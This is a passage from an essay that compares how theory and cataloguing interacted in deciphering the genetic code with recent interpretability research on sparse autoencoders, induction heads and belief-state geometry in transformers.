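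Neighbouring holes share bases, so the code *overlaps*. In effect, bases 1, 2 and 3 specify the first amino acid, bases 2, 3 and 4 the second, and so on. The scheme was easy to test because the overlap limited which amino acids could be neighbours. Sydney Brenner recalls in Web of Stories' *Overlapping triplet code* that Crick showed the scheme could not produce the protein sequences already known.

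Gamow's idea was useful even though it was wrong. Crick later said it mattered because it was an abstract theory of coding, free of unnecessary chemical detail (quoted in a historical bibliography's entry on *Possible relation between deoxyribonucleic acid and protein structures*). It also prompted a small piece of classification when Watson and Crick, replying to a letter from Gamow in the summer of 1953, drew up the standard list of twenty amino acids (Crick, 1963, *On the Genetic Code*).

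Gamow then founded the RNA Tie Club, a group of twenty scientists who exchanged ideas about the code. Stegmann (2015), in *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered*, lists sixteen schemes proposed between 1953 and 1958. None was the real code, which nobody proposed before the experiments of the 1960s.

### Brenner counts neighbours

Refuting Gamow's scheme left a huge number of others, since a theorist could always assign the triplets to different amino acids. Robert Ledley, a computer specialist in the club, estimated that a machine testing a million assignments a second since the Roman Empire would still be far from finished. Brenner found an argument that covered all the assignments at once.

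Brenner's first version of the argument was statistical. In an overlapping triplet code, two neighbouring amino acids take up four bases, which can be arranged in 4⁴ = 256 ways. But twenty amino acids can form 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs, so at least 144 pairs could never occur. Biochemists had not sequenced enough protein to tell whether any pairs were missing, but Brenner calculated from the pairs they had found that so many were unlikely to be missing.

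In 1957 he published a proof that did not depend on probabilities. Project Biodiversify's *Dr. Sydney Brenner* (2020) gives students its conclusion, that overlapping triplets cannot code for amino acids. The argument works by counting neighbours:

1. In an overlapping code, GAC must be followed by a triplet that begins with AC. There are four of these: ACA, ACC, ACG and ACU. (U is uracil, which replaces thymine in RNA.) Likewise, only four triplets can come before GAC.
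2. An amino acid that has *n* different neighbours on one side therefore needs at least *n*/4 triplets, rounded up. If biochemists have found 13 different amino acids after leucine, for example, leucine needs at least four triplets.
3. Do this for both sides of each amino acid, keep the larger number, and add up the results for all twenty.
4. If the total is more than 64, there are not enough triplets, however anyone assigns them.

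The known sequences already pushed the total above 64. (If every amino acid could stand next to every other, each would need five triplets, or 100 in all.)

An incomplete catalogue was enough for this argument, because new sequences could only add neighbours and raise the total. Brenner had the whole of insulin and many fragments of other proteins, some only two or three amino acids long. Insulin alone would not have been enough, since its two chains contain only 49 pairs of neighbours. His argument therefore depended on sequences that biochemists had determined mostly to find out how particular proteins work. But he also needed a precise theory to refute, without which nobody would have counted neighbours in this way.

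Brenner's proof assumed that all species use the same code, because he pooled proteins from different species. As Strasser points out, it also excluded only codes in which neighbouring triplets share two bases. If they share only one, each triplet can have sixteen neighbours on each side, so far fewer triplets are needed.

Experiments on the tobacco mosaic virus provided stronger evidence against an overlapping code. If the code overlapped as much as possible, changing one base would usually alter three neighbouring amino acids. Two laboratories treated the virus with nitrous acid, which changes single bases, and found that usually only one amino acid changed. When two changed, they were not neighbours.

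A larger collection of sequences did not guarantee a better answer. Richard Eck, at the National Cancer Institute, compiled 61 protein sequences, the largest collection yet published, and aligned them with related ones. He concluded that the code was partly overlapping and proposed a complete solution, though he had himself remarked that any way of arranging the published sequences "will produce some sort of pattern". Brenner had used fewer sequences, but he used them to test a specific prediction of a theory, which was much safer.

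### A code without commas

If triplets do not overlap, something must determine where each one begins. GACCUGCUA could be read as GAC CUG CUA, but starting one base later gives ACC UGC. Crick, Griffith and Orgel considered two answers in *Comma-less Codes* (1956), a note to the RNA Tie Club that they published the following year. The cell might start at one end and take the bases three at a time. Or only some triplets might stand for amino acids, chosen so that a reading that starts in the wrong place contains none of them. They had no evidence for or against the first idea, so they worked out the second.

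It allows at most twenty amino acids:

1. AAA must be nonsense. Otherwise two copies of its amino acid in a row would give AAAAAA, which contains AAA in the wrong places too. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 64 − 4 = 60 triplets.
2. If ACG stands for an amino acid, two copies in a row give ACGACG. This contains CGA and GAC in the wrong places, so both must be nonsense.
3. The 60 triplets form 20 sets of three like this one, and at most one member of each set can stand for an amino acid. So there are at most 60 ÷ 3 = 20.

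God Plays Dice (2008) gives the count this way. Crick and his co-authors reached the same total of 20 by adding at most twelve triplets with two identical bases to at most eight with three different ones.

They also showed that a code can reach this limit. With the bases ordered A, C, G, U, exactly twenty triplets have a first base that comes before the second and a third base that does not come after the second. If only these triplets are allowed, a reading that starts at the second base of one is nonsense because that base does not come before the next. A reading that starts at the third base is also nonsense because it ends with the first two bases of the next triplet, which are in the wrong order to end an allowed triplet.

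The code was beautiful but wrong, because cells start at a fixed point and read three bases at a time, the possibility that Crick, Griffith and Orgel had set aside. They had not claimed much for the code. Their note opened with Francis Bacon's remark that "the subtlety of nature is greater many times than the subtlety of argument", and ended by saying that the result might conceivably have some biological importance but made "a nice problem" in any case. Mathematicians agreed that the problem was a nice one, and *Comma-Free Codes* (1958) extended the counting to other alphabets and longer words.

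Theorists had drawn wrong conclusions from the number twenty before. Brenner told Web of Stories that when Gamow's triplets also fell into twenty groups, people thought they had reached "the magic number". A third family of schemes, in which the order of the three bases does not matter, also gives twenty: 4 triplets with all bases the same, 12 combinations with two the same and 4 with all different. With *n* kinds of base, this scheme allows *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6 amino acids and the comma-free code allows (*n*³ − *n*)/3. The two formulas give 10 and 8 for three bases and 35 and 40 for five, but both happen to give 20 for four. The three theories were incompatible and all were false, yet each accounted for the number of amino acids that everyone already knew.

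### Adding and removing letters

In *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins* (1961), Crick, Barnett and colleagues bred phages to work out how cells read the genetic code. They used one gene of T4, one of the seven phages that Delbrück's group had agreed to study. They had no sequence for the gene or its protein, and only had to see whether a phage could grow on a strain of bacteria where growth required a working copy of the gene.

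They started with a mutant made with proflavin, a dye that they thought adds or removes bases. The mutant could not grow on the strain, but some of its descendants could. Nearly all of those descendants still had the original mutation, and a second mutation nearby compensated for it. Each second mutation also disabled the gene on its own.

A sentence made of three-letter words shows how two faults can cancel out:

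| Change | How it reads in threes |
|---|---|
| None | THE OLD MAN SAW HIS DOG RUN |
| One letter added | THE XOL DMA NSA WHI SDO GRU N |
| One added, one removed later | THE XOL DMA NSA HIS DOG RUN |
| Two added | THE XOL DYM ANS AWH ISD OGR UN |
| Three added | THE XOL DYM ANZ SAW HIS DOG RUN |

Adding a letter to a gene garbles everything after it. Removing a letter further on corrects the words that follow, leaving only a short garbled stretch, and the protein can sometimes still work. Adding three letters has the same effect because they make up a whole word, whereas it would take four if words had four letters.

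Crick and colleagues called the original mutation "plus" and those that compensated for it "minus", without knowing which kind added a base. They collected about eighty mutants, classed each as plus or minus, and combined them in new ways:

| Combination | Number tried | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plus or two minus | 14 | None works | None worked |
| One plus and one minus | 28 | 19 work and 9 do not | As predicted in all 28 |
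| Three plus or three minus | 6 | All work | All worked |

In the nine expected failures, they thought the garbled stretch would contain a triplet that the cell could not use. They had worked out the theory before doing these experiments. Brenner and others later put even more plus mutations into one gene. The gene worked with six of them, but not with four or five.

The results also suggested that most triplets stand for some amino acid, so that several often stand for the same one. If 44 of the 64 triplets stood for no amino acid, a stretch of ten misread triplets would have only about one chance in 100,000 of avoiding all 44, yet the phages tolerated longer misread stretches.

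Theory did very well here. The team inferred from the growth of viruses on a dish that cells read a gene three bases at a time from a fixed starting point, though they could not quite rule out six. They also predicted that a mutant with one plus and one minus mutation would have a run of altered amino acids between them. *The genetic code* (Crick, 1967) describes how another group later found such a mutant, with five changed amino acids in a row. But the virus experiments did not show what any particular triplet stood for.

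### From UUU to the codon table

Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei identified the first triplet by making an artificial message, RNA whose bases were all uracil. They added it to a protein-making extract of broken-open *E. coli* bacteria, using a series of tubes that each held a different radioactive amino acid. According to The Scientist's *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961*, in the tube with labelled phenylalanine, the radioactivity ended up in the ribosomes, the structures that make protein. If the code used triplets, UUU stood for phenylalanine.

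Nirenberg startled an audience in Moscow with this result in August 1961. UUU was one of the four triplets that the comma-free code had excluded at the first step. Nirenberg and Matthaei had assumed that RNA carries instructions for proteins, but they did not need Gamow's diamond code, Brenner's proof or any theory of how the code separates its triplets.

Crick and colleagues wrote at the end of 1961 that biochemists might solve the code within a year. It took nearly five. Biochemists first used RNA that contained two or three bases in random order. From the proportions of bases and amino acids, they could estimate which bases a triplet contained, but not their order. Two later methods solved this:

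- *Binding.* In 1964 Nirenberg and Philip Leder found that a single triplet makes a ribosome hold on to the matching amino acid, together with the small RNA molecule that carries it. A filter catches the ribosomes and whatever is attached to them, so radioactivity on the filter identifies the amino acid. Chemists made all 64 triplets, and this test identified the amino acid for just over three-quarters of them.
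- *Repeats.* Har Gobind Khorana made RNA with a repeating sequence. UCUCUCUC… can be read only as UCU and CUC in turn, and it produced a chain of alternating serine and leucine. The binding test had already shown that UCU means serine, so CUC must mean leucine.

The table that Crick presented in May 1966 assigned a meaning to every one of the 64 triplets except UGA. Two triplets are stop signals, and UGA turned out to be a third. The other 61 are divided unevenly among the amino acids. Leucine, serine and arginine have six triplets each, while methionine and tryptophan have one each.

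No theorist had predicted this arrangement, and perhaps no theorist could have. Crick argued in 1963 that if the code had a logical foundation, it made sense to use all the evidence, good and bad, to try to deduce it. But if the code was the result of accidents early in evolution, he said, there was little point in guessing what a triplet meant, and researchers would have to prove the meaning of each one separately.

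Biologists later found that a few organisms use slightly different codes. In *Ode to the Code*, the science writer Brian Hayes takes this as a sign that natural selection may have improved the code. But knowing that selection favours good codes is not nearly enough to deduce which one it produced.

The catalogues played a smaller part in this stage. Once a few triplets were known, researchers used collections of mutant proteins to narrow down the rest, because most mutations change only one base. If changing one base in UUU replaces phenylalanine with another amino acid, the new triplet must be one of nine. The biochemist Severo Ochoa used virus mutants in this way, and Thomas Jukes used 48 amino acid changes from a wide range of species.

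Crick also used such collections to check the finished table. If changes from one amino acid to another were random, about half would need at least two new bases. He looked at 36 abnormal human haemoglobins and at mutants of the tobacco virus and of an *E. coli* enzyme, and across all three sets he found only one change that seemed to need two. He left out a second, from the *E. coli* enzyme, because it had occurred only once and never reversed, as one would expect of a rare double change. This was good evidence for the table, and for the idea that people, viruses and bacteria use much the same code.

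Attempts to deduce the genetic code failed, and the answer came mainly from experiments with artificial RNA. Biochemists had designed the sequences of much of this RNA themselves, and no survey of natural proteins would have included them. This history only partly fits the position that description must come first, which implies that the attempts at deduction should have failed for lack of data and that a growing body of description should have supplied the answer.

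### Dayhoff's Atlas

Some molecular biologists also became collectors through their work on the code. Strasser points out that biochemists who compared sequences usually studied one protein or a small family of proteins. The theorists of the RNA Tie Club were the first to collect sequences from every protein and organism they could find, because even two neighbouring amino acids might be a clue. Gamow and two other members filled four pages of a 1956 review with all the protein sequences then known.

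Margaret Dayhoff, who had a doctorate in quantum chemistry, joined Ledley's research foundation near Washington in 1960. She and Ledley wrote programs that could assemble the overlapping fragments of a protein into a complete sequence in under five minutes. Biochemists ignored the programs, but the work led her to compile published sequences. In 1965 she, Eck and Ledley published the *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure*. According to Strasser, it was the first collection of related sequences that was not tied to a particular research question. The *Atlas* later served as a model for DNA and RNA databases such as GenBank.

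The *Atlas* came after the main theoretical questions about the code had been answered, although it looks like the kind of catalogue expected at the start of a science. Two of its three compilers had worked on the code themselves. In this case a theoretical problem gave people a reason to collect data, and the collection continued after the problem was solved.

### Protein taxonomy and the molecular clock

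Crick had expected something like this. In a lecture in London in September 1957, he set out his ideas about how genes specify proteins (*Happy 60th birthday central dogma*, Why Evolution Is True, 2017). In the version published in 1958, he forecast a new subject, "protein taxonomy", which would compare the amino acid sequences of different species. He thought these sequences might contain a great deal of hidden information about evolution.

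Biochemists were already making such comparisons, but mostly to find out which parts of a protein matter. Hans Tuppy, who studied a protein called cytochrome c in Vienna, turned the reasoning round in a 1958 lecture. The more two species' proteins differ, he suggested, the further apart the species are in evolution. In 1962 Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling added that the differences build up at a constant rate, an idea now known as the *molecular clock*. Suppose fossils show that two lineages separated 100 million years ago, and a protein now differs between them at 20 positions. If the same protein differs at 5 positions in another pair of species, their lineages separated about 25 million years ago. (This ignores positions that have changed more than once.)

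The clock depended on comparing proteins from different organisms, since a single organism's proteins don't show how fast they have changed. It did not depend on the *Atlas*, which came out three years later. The clock also depended on theory. According to Strasser, biochemists did not build family trees from sequences in the 1950s because they had few complete sequences and because, until about 1960, they were not sure that genes alone determine the sequence of a protein. Once they had settled that question, they could treat differences between proteins as a record of mutations.

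Strasser and de Chadarevian (2011), in *The Comparative and the Exemplary*, argue that historians have paid too much attention to the few model organisms of early molecular biology, and that the field also relied heavily on collections and comparisons, including in its work on the code. The evidence supports them, unless they mean that collections supplied the answer. Brenner's proof and Crick's checks used proteins from many sources, but the codon table's entries came mainly from extracts of *E. coli*.

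The two approaches also depend on each other. Biologists could apply the *E. coli* code to people only because comparisons suggested that the code is nearly universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more generally that comparing species later supported the assumption that living things are similar enough at the molecular level for a few model organisms to represent the rest.

### The four questions for the code and the clock

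| Question | General form of the code (1961) | Codon table (1966) | Molecular clock (1962) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an earlier catalogue? | Yes: insulin and fragments of other proteins | Yes: protein sequences and collections of mutants | Yes: sequences of the same protein from several species |
| Did the theorists use it? | Yes, to rule out overlapping codes, but the evidence for triplets came from breeding phages | Yes, to narrow the choices and check the results | Yes |
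| Did its makers work without a theory? | Most had no theory of the code | Some did, but others collected virus mutants in order to solve the code | They had the theory of evolution, but not the clock |
| Could the theory plausibly have come without it? | Yes: virus mutants gave separate evidence against overlap | Yes, though with less assurance that it applied beyond *E. coli* | As a guess, perhaps; as a measured rate, no |

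The codon table is a catalogue of 64 entries that nobody has derived from a shorter rule. Biochemists could compile it because they already had a theory that three bases, read from a fixed starting point, stand for one amino acid. Without that theory, they would not have known which molecules to make or how many entries to expect.

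## The order of theory and cataloguing in interpretability so far

The long lists of features that interpretability researchers published in 2023 and 2024 came after a theory, as the codon table did. Researchers used the theory to define what an entry should be, then built a tool to look for such entries. Nobody has confirmed this theory as thoroughly as biochemists confirmed that cells read bases in threes. But the lists are easy enough to compile again from scratch that researchers can check whether they get the same entries twice.

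### From puzzling neurons to long lists

In interpretability, observation came before theory. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recall that researchers once hoped to understand networks neuron by neuron, but neurons with several unrelated meanings made this difficult. In 2020, Olah and colleagues saw a possible reason for such neurons in InceptionV1 and called it superposition. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer spreads this feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

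In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic turned the idea into a small mathematical model. They trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. A network kept about as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest when the features were active most of the time, but it kept more when each feature was rarely active. For example, it could fit five features into two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon.

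Research on word vectors offered another route to this theory. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had argued that the vector a language model assigns to an ambiguous word like "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings. They recovered the meanings using sparse coding, a technique that neuroscientists had used in the 1990s to model the visual cortex. So describing puzzling neurons helped produce the theory but was probably not necessary for it.

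Sparse autoencoders apply the same technique to a network's activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, name superposition as the main motivation for them. In 2023 two groups found dictionary entries for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology in small language models. By 2024 others had built dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million entries.

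In interpretability, description therefore came first, then theory, then a catalogue that depends on the theory. A sparse autoencoder can only return a list of separate directions, whether or not the network stores everything that way. Researchers also choose the number of entries in advance, whereas biochemists could not choose the number of code words in the genetic code, which is 64.

### Changing only the seed

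Training starts from random numbers determined by a "seed". If a dictionary records real divisions in a network, a different seed should give much the same dictionary. This seemed to be true in 2024, when *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported that training was robust to a change of seed, based on two seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this more strictly:

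1. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both saw the same text in the same order.
2. They paired each entry in one dictionary with a single entry in the other, choosing the pairs that made the average similarity as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.
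3. An entry has one direction for detecting a feature and another for rewriting the activations. They counted an entry as shared only if both directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

The autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their entries. With a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and 131,000 entries, the figure fell to 30 per cent. Among nine autoencoders trained on the small model, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

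Many of the unmatched entries made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its behaviour well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). A feature with a sensible label may therefore not appear in a second run. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

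Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that researchers could do much better and should make consistency a standard test. They used the TopK design, which keeps only the *k* largest entries for each input. They adapted a theorem that, roughly, only one dictionary can rewrite the activations perfectly if every activation is a sum of *k* features, no two such sums coincide, and there is enough data. In an artificial test with 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK's dictionary had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true one, compared with 0.63 for the standard design. On a real language model, two TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.80. This is an average over all pairs, so it can't be compared directly with a 30 per cent share of matches.

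Two later studies measured how often each entry recurs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders at each of three values of *k* on an even smaller model. Both studies compared only the rewriting directions and let several entries share a partner, so their matching rule is a little looser than Paulo and Belrose's.

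| Study | Model | Entries | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Found in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Found in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Found in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, *k* = 64 | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Found in both of two other runs | 64% |
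| Lim and colleagues, *k* = 128 | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Found in both of two other runs | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues, *k* = 256 | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Found in both of two other runs | 3% |

The best results come from the smallest models and dictionaries, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to catalogue a large model. The last three rows are more troubling, because the network and the text are the same and only a setting chosen by the researcher has changed. (At *k* = 256 most entries had almost stopped responding to anything, but even among the live ones only about 16 per cent were stable.)

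The entries that recur seem to be the ones that matter. In GPT-2, about half recurred nearly every time and a tenth almost never did. Removing unstable entries barely worsened the rewritten activations or the model's predictions, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as they did stable entries in the comparison. Labels for unstable entries mentioned fragments of words in 39 per cent of cases, against 11 per cent for stable entries. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

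They also improved the catalogue by pooling the dictionaries from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the entries that recurred most often and training the result briefly. The new dictionary was more stable and reconstructed activations about as accurately as an ordinary one. Lim and colleagues looked for a method that needed less computation and found that they could predict fairly well from a single run which entries would recur. The best predictor was how close an entry lay to its neighbours in the dictionary. Entries with close neighbours recurred most, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated ones to.

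### What agreement between runs can show

Agreement between runs serves as evidence here, much as agreement between characters did for naturalists. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.036. A cosine of 0.7 is about nineteen times that, so chance can't explain why thousands of entries recur.

Gerasimov and colleagues checked this with a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The stable share fell sharply, as expected if stability reflects what a model has learned. Automatic labelling did not reveal that the network was untrained, because many of its entries still received labels that scored well.

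But two runs are much less independent than two characters of a plant, because they use the same method on the same activations, usually with the text in the same order. Two botanists who both count stamens will likewise agree about almost every plant, but Linnaeus's classes based on stamens will still be artificial. Agreement between runs rules out accidents of the starting point, but not a bias in the method, which would affect every run. Agreement between different methods or different sizes of dictionary is a better counterpart to agreement between characters.

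Disagreement between lists is also harder to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries, taken together, occupied much the same region of the space in every run, although the individual directions differed. They reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 nearly every time, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. A plane has no natural pair of axes, so the axes can differ from run to run. Two lists can therefore disagree entry by entry and both describe the plane fairly, whereas naturalists who disagreed about a group usually thought that at least one of them was wrong.

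### Changing the size of the dictionary

To test whether dictionaries of different sizes agree, Leask and colleagues trained eight on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger ones into smaller ones. If an added entry made the rewriting more accurate, it held information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the rewriting worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which was now counted twice.

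The smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 entries in the second smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". A naturalist could accept these additions, since a longer flora contains more plants, and could also accept a broad entry splitting into several narrow ones, as a genus divides into species.

More seriously, some entries in large dictionaries combined several entries from small ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe any coloured shape, but it needs two active entries each time, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. Training rewards using few entries at a time, so a large dictionary tends to learn the nine combinations even if the network stores the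 six simpler features.

To see how common this was, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It described each direction using about four of 2,304 simpler ones, and accounted for 55 per cent of the variation among the original directions. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

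So the features in a larger dictionary are not just subdivisions of those in a smaller one. "Einstein" belongs under both "scientists" and "Germany", whereas a species belongs to one genus. This is not a problem if features don't form a tree, and no existing theory implies that they should. But it means that what counts as a feature depends partly on the dictionary size a researcher chooses. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

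### A test with known features

Nobody has a correct list of a real network's directions to compare a dictionary with. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations for which superposition was true, using 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They then gave four kinds of autoencoder the right number of entries and level of sparsity.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, as expected from Song and colleagues' theorem. The other three kinds recovered almost none, although they accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the data. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its entries are wrong.

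They also used real language models to compare fully trained autoencoders with ones in which some of the numbers were kept at or near their random starting values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well their entries could be labelled, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for how well researchers could use them to edit a model's behaviour. The usual tests of quality can therefore barely distinguish a learned catalogue from a largely random one.

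These results cast doubt on the catalogues but don't refute the theory. Three of the four tools failed on data that fitted the theory exactly, so their failures on real networks can't show whether superposition is true or false.

### Google DeepMind's test of usefulness

An imperfect list might still be useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to be transformative, they should already make something possible that simpler tools did not.

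They compared it with a *linear probe*, a classifier that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including some that used tricks for evading safeguards not seen in training. They expected a classifier that used only a few dictionary entries to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer ways to fit irrelevant details.

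The linear probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly on both sets. No single dictionary entry could separate the two kinds of prompt, even in the training data. A combination of about 20 entries did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had expected. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing its own disappointing results and several others. Among the others, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve performance.

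Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test whether the dictionaries were accurate. He thought that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a classifier with unfamiliar prompts. This seems right. Botanists put potatoes and deadly nightshade in the same family, which is a natural group but a poor guide to what is safe to eat. Someone replied to Marks that if researchers defend the tool as useful, it ought to work on tasks they care about.

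The entries did help with exploration. One that responded to question marks separated the two kinds of training prompt suspiciously well, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar results with simpler tools, so even this advantage may be small.

### Induction heads

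The discovery of induction heads owed less to theory. They occur in *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention heads let each position in a text draw on earlier positions. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues were taking apart transformers with only one or two layers when they found pairs of heads that worked together:

1. In the first layer, one head marks each word with the word before it. After "Harry Potter", the position of "Potter" carries a note that "Harry" came just before.
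2. When "Harry" appears again, a head in the second layer looks for a position with that note. It finds "Potter" and makes the model more likely to predict it.

The team tested this with random strings of words repeated several times. Such text has no grammar or meaning, so a model can predict the repeats only by copying. The team had a mathematical way of separating which words a head attends to from what it copies, but this had not led them to expect these heads. This resembles Dufay's experiments on electricity, in which a systematic search found something no theory had predicted.

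In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues tracked induction heads through training. The heads formed during a short period early on, when models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the team changed the models' design so that the heads could form sooner, the improvement came sooner too. Removing the heads from small models took away much of this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared together.

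Theorists then had something definite to explain. Ezra Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The models first learned which symbols were common, then quite suddenly formed an induction head that tracked which symbol follows which. But Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2025 that a different kind of head is mainly responsible when larger models learn a task from a few examples. The original observation of induction heads has held up, but the claim about their importance has narrowed. Many of the heads Yin and Steinhardt identified had begun as induction heads earlier in training, which someone who looked only at the finished model would have missed.

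### The predicted shape of beliefs

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, started instead with theory. They used computational mechanics, which physicists had developed to study the limits of prediction, to work out what a network's activations should look like before they examined any.

The idea is easiest to see in a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point can't tell which of the three is next, but each digit is a clue. The observer's *belief state* is the set of probabilities for the possible positions:

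| Digits seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Three of the rows give the same odds for the next digit but different beliefs, and the differences will affect later predictions. A network trained only to predict the next digit therefore still has a reason to keep track of the whole belief. For a process with hidden states 1, 2 and 3, the rule for updating it after seeing a symbol *x* is

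new belief in state *j* = (b₁T₁ⱼ + b₂T₂ⱼ + b₃T₃ⱼ) / P(*x*)

where bᵢ is the old belief in state *i*, Tᵢⱼ is the probability that the process in state *i* produces *x* and moves to state *j*, and P(*x*) is the overall probability of *x*.

With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues chose a process for which the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. They trained a transformer on symbols from this process, looked for the best flat view of its 64-dimensional activations, and found the fractal there. It became sharper during training and also appeared for inputs they had not used to find the view. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

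A second process tested whether the network stored more than its next prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not distances between next-symbol predictions nearly as well (0.31). In this case the pattern was spread over several layers and did not appear in any single one. Someone labelling entries one at a time would probably not have found it.

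The theory did not predict that trained networks would store beliefs in this simple linear way. A hand-built transformer had solved the second task perfectly without doing this, so Shai and colleagues had to discover it by experiment. The processes they studied were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols.

Later work extended the result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) described how attention could carry out a restricted form of the updating. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reported that when several hidden processes produce the data together, a transformer keeps a separate belief about each in its own part of the space. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary language models that had not been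 trained on such data. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden processes as a prompt. A linear readout of the activations recovered the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the stored belief with another one, the model's predictions shifted to match, though they could not rule out that the shift came entirely from the part of the belief that gives the next prediction.

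Ordinary language is harder because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) created a known hidden state by steering a language model along one of eight directions from a sparse autoencoder as it wrote ordinary-looking text. The active direction changed from time to time, always to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on the text tracked the hidden direction moderately well (R² of 0.49). Its average internal states for the eight directions also fitted the true ring order better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Here the catalogue of features supplied the directions for testing a theory that had come from elsewhere.

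There is still little evidence from unaltered language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained model for groups of entries that form such shapes, and only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. If networks do store beliefs this way, that might help explain why some dictionary entries don't recur between runs, because a triangle of beliefs lies in a plane, and different runs can divide a plane differently.

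### Which earlier history this resembles

| Question | Superposition | Theories of how induction heads form | Belief-state geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an earlier catalogue? | Yes, of neurons and circuits studied by hand | Only descriptions of heads in small models | No |
| Did the theorists use it? | Yes: neurons with several unrelated meanings posed the problem | Yes | They started from a theory of prediction |
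| Did its makers work without a theory? | They already suspected that features are directions | They had mathematical tools but no prediction of these heads | There were no makers |
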